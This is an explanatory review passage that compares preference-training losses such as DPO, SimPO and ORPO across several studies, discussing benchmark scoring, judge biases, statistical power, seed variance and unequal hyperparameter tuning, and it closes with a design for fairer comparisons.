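Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on UltraChat, a set of about 208,000 conversations, and then trained the fine-tuned models with each loss on about 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. For most losses they tried at least six values of $\beta$ and three or four learning rates.

DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are *pairwise* losses, which depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. ORPO scores a response by its log-odds, $\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$, and needs no reference model. APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT are *pointwise* losses, which also push each response's score towards its own target level. The table gives the best result for each loss, and the AlpacaEval 2 scores are corrected for length.

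| Loss | AlpacaEval 2, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | Mean of three best settings, 8B | Arena-Hard, 8B | MT-Bench, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 11.43 | 26.82 | 26.16 | 19.0 | 5.31 |
| IPO | 11.24 | 28.18 | 27.07 | 19.1 | 5.22 |
| SimPO | 10.56 | 27.65 | 26.99 | 21.5 | 5.31 |
| ORPO | 10.67 | 28.25 | 25.67 | 20.9 | 5.52 |
| APO-Zero | 10.36 | 23.15 | 22.52 | 17.3 | 5.16 |
| NCA | 10.33 | 23.21 | 22.51 | 15.1 | 5.09 |
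| Cal-DPO | 10.62 | 23.19 | 22.75 | 15.2 | 5.14 |
| ASFT | 10.63 | 20.82 | 20.26 | 13.5 | 4.96 |

The standard error of an AlpacaEval score at 8B is about 0.8 points, so the pairwise losses are hard to tell apart. ORPO leads DPO by 1.4 points at its best setting but trails it by 0.5 when the three best settings are averaged. SimPO's lead of 2.5 points on Arena-Hard is also uncertain, because its 95% interval overlaps with DPO's.

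The gap between the two groups is clearer. Of the 70 ways to split eight losses into two groups of four, the pairwise–pointwise split gave the largest gap in the expected direction on every benchmark at 8B ($p=1/70=0.014$). On Mistral 7B, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one on both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. At 3B the results were mixed. When 3B models summarised Reddit posts, those trained with seven of the eight losses won between 90% and 93% of 500 comparisons with reference summaries, which leaves little room for differences.

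The four pointwise losses scored lower here, even though each contains an anchor that should protect against likelihood displacement. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise training uses some of a model's capacity to shift the average score for each prompt, which doesn't affect the ranking. In a toy experiment with prompt-specific biases in the data, the pairwise losses did better only for networks of intermediate size. This fits the pattern in the language models, but the explanation remains a hypothesis.

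Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, tested more losses on a narrower task. Li trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on pairs of its own solutions to GSM8K maths problems, using 20 losses with five random seeds each. DPO averaged 49.8%, label smoothing (cDPO) 50.7%, IPO 52.4%, DPOP 53.6% and ORPO 53.9%. After correcting for 19 comparisons, Li found no variant significantly better than DPO and concluded that changing the loss brings negligible gains.

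That conclusion is too strong. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds. With five runs per loss, a variant would need a true advantage of about 7.5 points to have an 80% chance of passing the corrected test, but Li claims the same chance for an advantage of one point. DPOP's lead of 3.9 points has an uncorrected 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 6.9, so it could be a useful improvement. Changing the seed also did not always change the training. For 12 of the 20 losses, all five runs ended with exactly the same training loss, because the software that shuffles the data did not use the seed.

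SimPO was the only loss that differed significantly from DPO, scoring 11.5 points lower. Li says that each variant ran at its published defaults, but SimPO used $\beta=0.1$ with a target margin of 0.5. Dividing the margin by $\beta$ shows that the average log-probability per token must be 5 nats higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one to reach the target. Gorbatovski and colleagues set this gap to 0.5 nats, as SimPO's inventors recommend, and found SimPO competitive.

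In Li's experiments with 7-billion-parameter models, SimPO scored highest on GSM8K, with 85.8% against DPO's 83.9%. That lead is about 1.4 standard errors on the benchmark's 1,319 test problems. Some of the differences between methods also reflect answer format more than mathematical ability. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model scores 62.9% when the scoring program searches flexibly for the answer, but 10.7% when it requires one format.

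*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) covered 17 algorithms in 3,500 runs, by Li's count, but at a single model size. Neither Li nor Gorbatovski and colleagues tested PIPA, MaPPO, AuxDPO, χPO or PEPO, so the evidence for those methods still comes from the people who proposed them.

### How the benchmarks produce a score

AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts. For each one, a judge model (GPT-4 Turbo in the standard version) compares the tested model's answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The raw score is the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer. The length-controlled score comes from a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preferences from which model is being tested, the difference in answer length and the difficulty of the prompt. Setting the length difference to zero gives an estimate of how often the tested model would win if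 its answers were as long as GPT-4 Turbo's.

The original Arena-Hard uses 500 harder prompts taken from real user queries and compares the model's answers with those of an older version of GPT-4. The judge sees each pair of answers in both orders and gives a verdict on a five-step scale. A Bradley–Terry model then converts the verdicts into a win rate. In MT-Bench, a judge rates the model's answers to 80 two-turn questions from 1 to 10, without comparing them to another model's, and the score is the average rating.

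A gain against a fixed opponent can differ greatly from the result of comparing two models directly. Suppose Bradley–Terry holds on each prompt and a new method changes a model's chances of beating that opponent as follows.

| Prompts | Old model beats opponent | New model beats opponent | New model beats old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half: close contests | 50% | 62% | 62% |
| Half: opponent nearly always wins | 2% | 1.2% | 37% |
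| All | 26% | 31.6% | 50% |

The benchmark shows a gain of 5.6 points, yet users who saw both models' answers would prefer each about equally often. The new model is worse on the difficult prompts, but this barely lowers its score because the old model almost always lost to the fixed opponent there too. The benchmark can also understate an improvement. Raising the chance of beating the opponent from 1% to 2% on every prompt adds only one point to the score, but it implies that the new model beats the old one 67% of the time.

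This may partly explain why MaPPO gained 13.7 points on Arena-Hard but won only 52.9% of direct comparisons with DPO. The judge's preferences may also change depending on which opponent a model is compared with. Yuan and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing their final SFT, DPO and HyPO models directly with one another on AlpacaEval.

### Length and the judge's taste

Judges tend to prefer longer answers, so a method can win by making a model wordier. When Gorbatovski and colleagues used only UltraFeedback for both stages of training, ORPO beat DPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval (24.1 against 23.4), but DPO led on the raw score (20.0 against 17.8). Length control removes only the length effect that its regression detects, not a judge's preference for headings, lists or a confident tone. The original Arena-Hard score has no correction for length.

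*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) lists two other known biases. Judges can favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, and they can favour text they wrote themselves. Showing each pair in both orders largely removes the position bias. Self-preference is harder to remove, and a related problem arises in training. GPT-4 supplied UltraFeedback's ratings, so a policy trained on them learns GPT-4's preferences, and a GPT-4 judge then scores its answers higher for matching them.

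Mahadik and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters by having a Qwen model and a Gemma model score the same answers from nine DPO settings at each of five model sizes. From 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, the judges ranked the settings almost identically, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.98. At 0.6 billion parameters, the correlation was −0.27, perhaps because the answers were too similar to tell apart. Agreement between the two judges makes it less likely that a ranking reflects the quirks of one judge, but both may share a bias, so a sample of human judgments is still useful.

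### How many comparisons are enough?

MaPPO's direct result, a win rate of 52.86% over DPO, is a realistic example of a small advantage. Suppose that this is the true rate. With $n$ independent comparisons, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.5286\times0.4714/n}$. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so to end exactly at 50% it needs

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\times0.5286\times0.4714}{0.0286^2}\approx1{,}170.$$

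Even with that many comparisons, the observed rate will be lower than the true rate half the time, and the interval will then include 50%. Detecting the advantage with 80% probability takes about 2,400 comparisons. The true rate is then 2.80 standard errors above 50%, so the interval will exclude 50% unless the observed rate is more than 0.84 standard errors too low, which happens 20% of the time.

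| Comparisons | Standard error, points | Chance of detecting a 52.86% win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 4.1 | 11% |
| 500 (Arena-Hard) | 2.2 | 25% |
| 805 (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 1.8 | 37% |
| 1,170 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 2,400 | 1.0 | 80% |

A single AlpacaEval run would therefore miss this advantage nearly two times in three. If researchers publish only significant results, the published gains will also be too large on average, because a small true advantage reaches significance only when noise inflates the estimate.

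These figures cover only variation between prompts. Retraining with the same method and a different seed gives a different model, and adding prompts does not reduce that variation. After fixing the seed problem, Li trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO twice and got 16.45% and 12.43% on GSM8K. At 1.5 billion parameters, three DPO runs had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points.

If the win rate between two newly trained models has a standard deviation of 2 points across seeds, then with one model per method and 2,400 comparisons the total standard error is about 2.2 points, and the 2.86-point advantage is no longer significant. Training five models per method and comparing them in pairs would reduce the standard error to about 1.4 points or less.

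### Unequal tuning

DPO's settings can matter far more than the choice of loss. Mahadik and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with many combinations of learning rate and $\beta$ and rated them on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. At 4 billion parameters, the best DPO setting scored about 295 points above the worst, so it would win 84.5% of comparisons between them. By comparison, MaPPO's 52.86% win rate over DPO is equivalent to a 20-point lead. The best DPO setting scored 176 points above the SFT model, but the worst settings scored below it.

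Settings that work well on one dataset often fail on another. When Mahadik and colleagues switched the preference data from Dolci-Instruct-DPO, a dataset from the Olmo project, to UltraFeedback, the best of the nine shared settings became the worst for both the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models. A baseline that uses settings from another paper is therefore not a tuned baseline. Validation loss is also a poor guide to choosing settings, since at 0.6 billion parameters the setting with the lowest loss had the worst chat scores.

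Giving both methods the same settings isn't a substitute for tuning each one. Yuan and colleagues compared HyPO with DPO using the same learning rate and $\beta=0.01$, both taken from an earlier DPO recipe. HyPO pushes harder on the pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly, so its best settings may differ from DPO's. *Pre-DPO* (2025) tuned its method separately from DPO and found that its method generally needed a larger $\beta$ than DPO did.

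In the experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues, the best $\beta$ for DPO on UltraFeedback was between 0.003 and 0.01, depending on the model. The DPO baselines for PIPA and MaPPO kept $\beta$ at 0.1, though that value may have suited their different data and starting models. Tuning $\beta$ raised ASFT's AlpacaEval score with the 8B model by 8.3 points, more than the 7.4-point gap between the best and worst of the eight tuned losses.

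Even this careful comparison did not tune every loss equally. On Mistral, it tested eleven values of $\beta$ for ORPO but only six for DPO, and on the 8-billion-parameter Llama it tested only one learning rate for SimPO. DPO's best learning rate was the highest one tested on that Llama and the lowest one tested on Mistral, so a wider search might have improved DPO's results.

A larger search also raises the best score by luck. If 24 settings are equally good and each score has an independent error of 0.8 points, the highest will on average be about 1.6 points above the true value. Scores on the same prompts share some of their error, so the real effect is smaller. It still favours the method that got more tries, unless the researchers pick the settings on one set of prompts and report results on another.

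### Other differences between the runs

MaPPO, ODPO, RDPO and PIPA with step labels all use information that DPO does not get, so when one of them beats DPO, the reason may be the extra information rather than the loss. When Gorbatovski and colleagues compared losses on the same binary preferences, the differences between the pairwise losses mostly disappeared. This suggests that the information matters more than the loss, although they did not test any method that uses scores.

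The starting model can also change the ranking. ORPO was designed to train a base model in one stage, with an SFT term in the loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues got 14.8% on AlpacaEval that way, and 24.1% when they fine-tuned the model first and then used ORPO without the SFT term. The amount of fine-tuning data also matters. ASFT beat ORPO and SimPO after fine-tuning on 3% of UltraChat, but came last after fine-tuning on the whole dataset. Every loss needed only about 10% of UltraChat to reach at least 95% of the score it got with the whole dataset.

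Success on the training task may not carry over to others. In Li's experiments at 1.5 billion parameters, five methods differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K but by only 0.54 points on the harder problems of MATH. On tests of general knowledge and common sense, six methods differed by 0.47 points. A developer who wants broad improvements should therefore expect much smaller gains than those on the benchmark closest to the training data.

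None of these independent comparisons deliberately flipped labels or removed part of the data's coverage, which are the problems rDPO and χPO address. A tie on ordinary data is therefore not evidence against them. But a developer with fairly clean, varied data and a tuned DPO run has little reason to expect an improvement from switching.

### Which changes do training recipes keep?

Developers who publish complete recipes have mostly kept DPO or made small changes to it. *Tulu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2025), an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, divides each log-ratio by the length of its response. In ordinary DPO, small changes per token add up over a long response and can produce a large margin from length alone. The developers adopted the normalised loss to reduce this length bias and because it did best in their tests.

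Gorbatovski and colleagues' results are consistent with a modest benefit from length normalisation. At 8B, the two pairwise losses that normalise for length, SimPO and ORPO, scored about two points higher than DPO and IPO on Arena-Hard, but there was little difference on AlpacaEval. SimPO and ORPO also leave out the reference model, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of normalisation.

Meta's 2024 Llama 3 recipe added an SFT term on the chosen responses to the DPO loss, with a weight of 0.2, to preserve the format of answers and stop the chosen responses from losing probability. The weight matters, because when Gorbatovski and colleagues added an SFT term at full weight to ORPO after a separate SFT stage, its AlpacaEval score fell from 24.1% to 13.4%.

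Hugging Face chose APO-Zero for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model released in 2025, because its developers found training more stable and results better in internal tests. This is consistent with the independent comparison, in which pointwise losses were close to the others at 3 billion parameters but fell behind at 7 and 8 billion. None of these three recipes puts an explicit prior on rewards or subtracts a penalty for uncertainty.

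Developers also tune their models for different goals. Mahadik and colleagues found that the best learning rate for their 4-billion-parameter model was $4\times10^{-7}$ on chat benchmarks but $2\times10^{-6}$ on fixed tests of abilities such as maths and common sense. A developer who cares mainly about chat can reasonably choose different settings, and perhaps a different loss, from one who cares mainly about those abilities.

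### Designing a fair test

A fair test starts every method from the same SFT model and uses the same preference pairs for training. If the new method uses reward scores, DPO should use them too, for instance as an offset or to filter out near ties. A run with shuffled scores would serve as a control. The results should also show how the SFT model performs before preference training.

Each method then needs the same number of trials over learning rate and $\beta$, with a wider search range if the best value is at the edge. Researchers should choose settings and checkpoints by judging generated answers to held-out prompts, as *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* did for its DPO and PPO runs, and use the test benchmarks only at the end. Early results can reduce the compute this takes. In Mahadik and colleagues' Qwen3 runs, the ranking of settings after 30% of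 training correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90.

With the settings fixed, the researchers would train each method again with at least five new seeds, after checking that the seed changes the order of the data. They would compare the models directly on at least 2,400 new prompts, showing each pair of answers in both orders to judges from two model families. They would also show a smaller sample to people who don't know which method produced which answer. They would report answer lengths and the results of several ability tests alongside the win rate.

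The same procedure should then be run on data with the fault that the new method is meant to correct. If the method is meant to be robust to label errors, the tests should cover both random flips and systematic mistakes, with the error rate estimated rather than supplied. If it is meant to handle poor coverage, the test prompts should be of a kind missing from the training data. The DPO baseline needs retuning under each condition, because a larger $\beta$ or earlier stopping may correct the same fault.

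The compute required is manageable. Running 16 settings for 30% of training, training the best four to completion and then training five final models takes the equivalent of 12.6 full runs per method. Gorbatovski and colleagues' runs took three to six hours on eight GPUs, so at that scale each method would need about 13 to 25 GPU-days per condition, excluding judging. By comparison, their whole study used 651 GPU-days.
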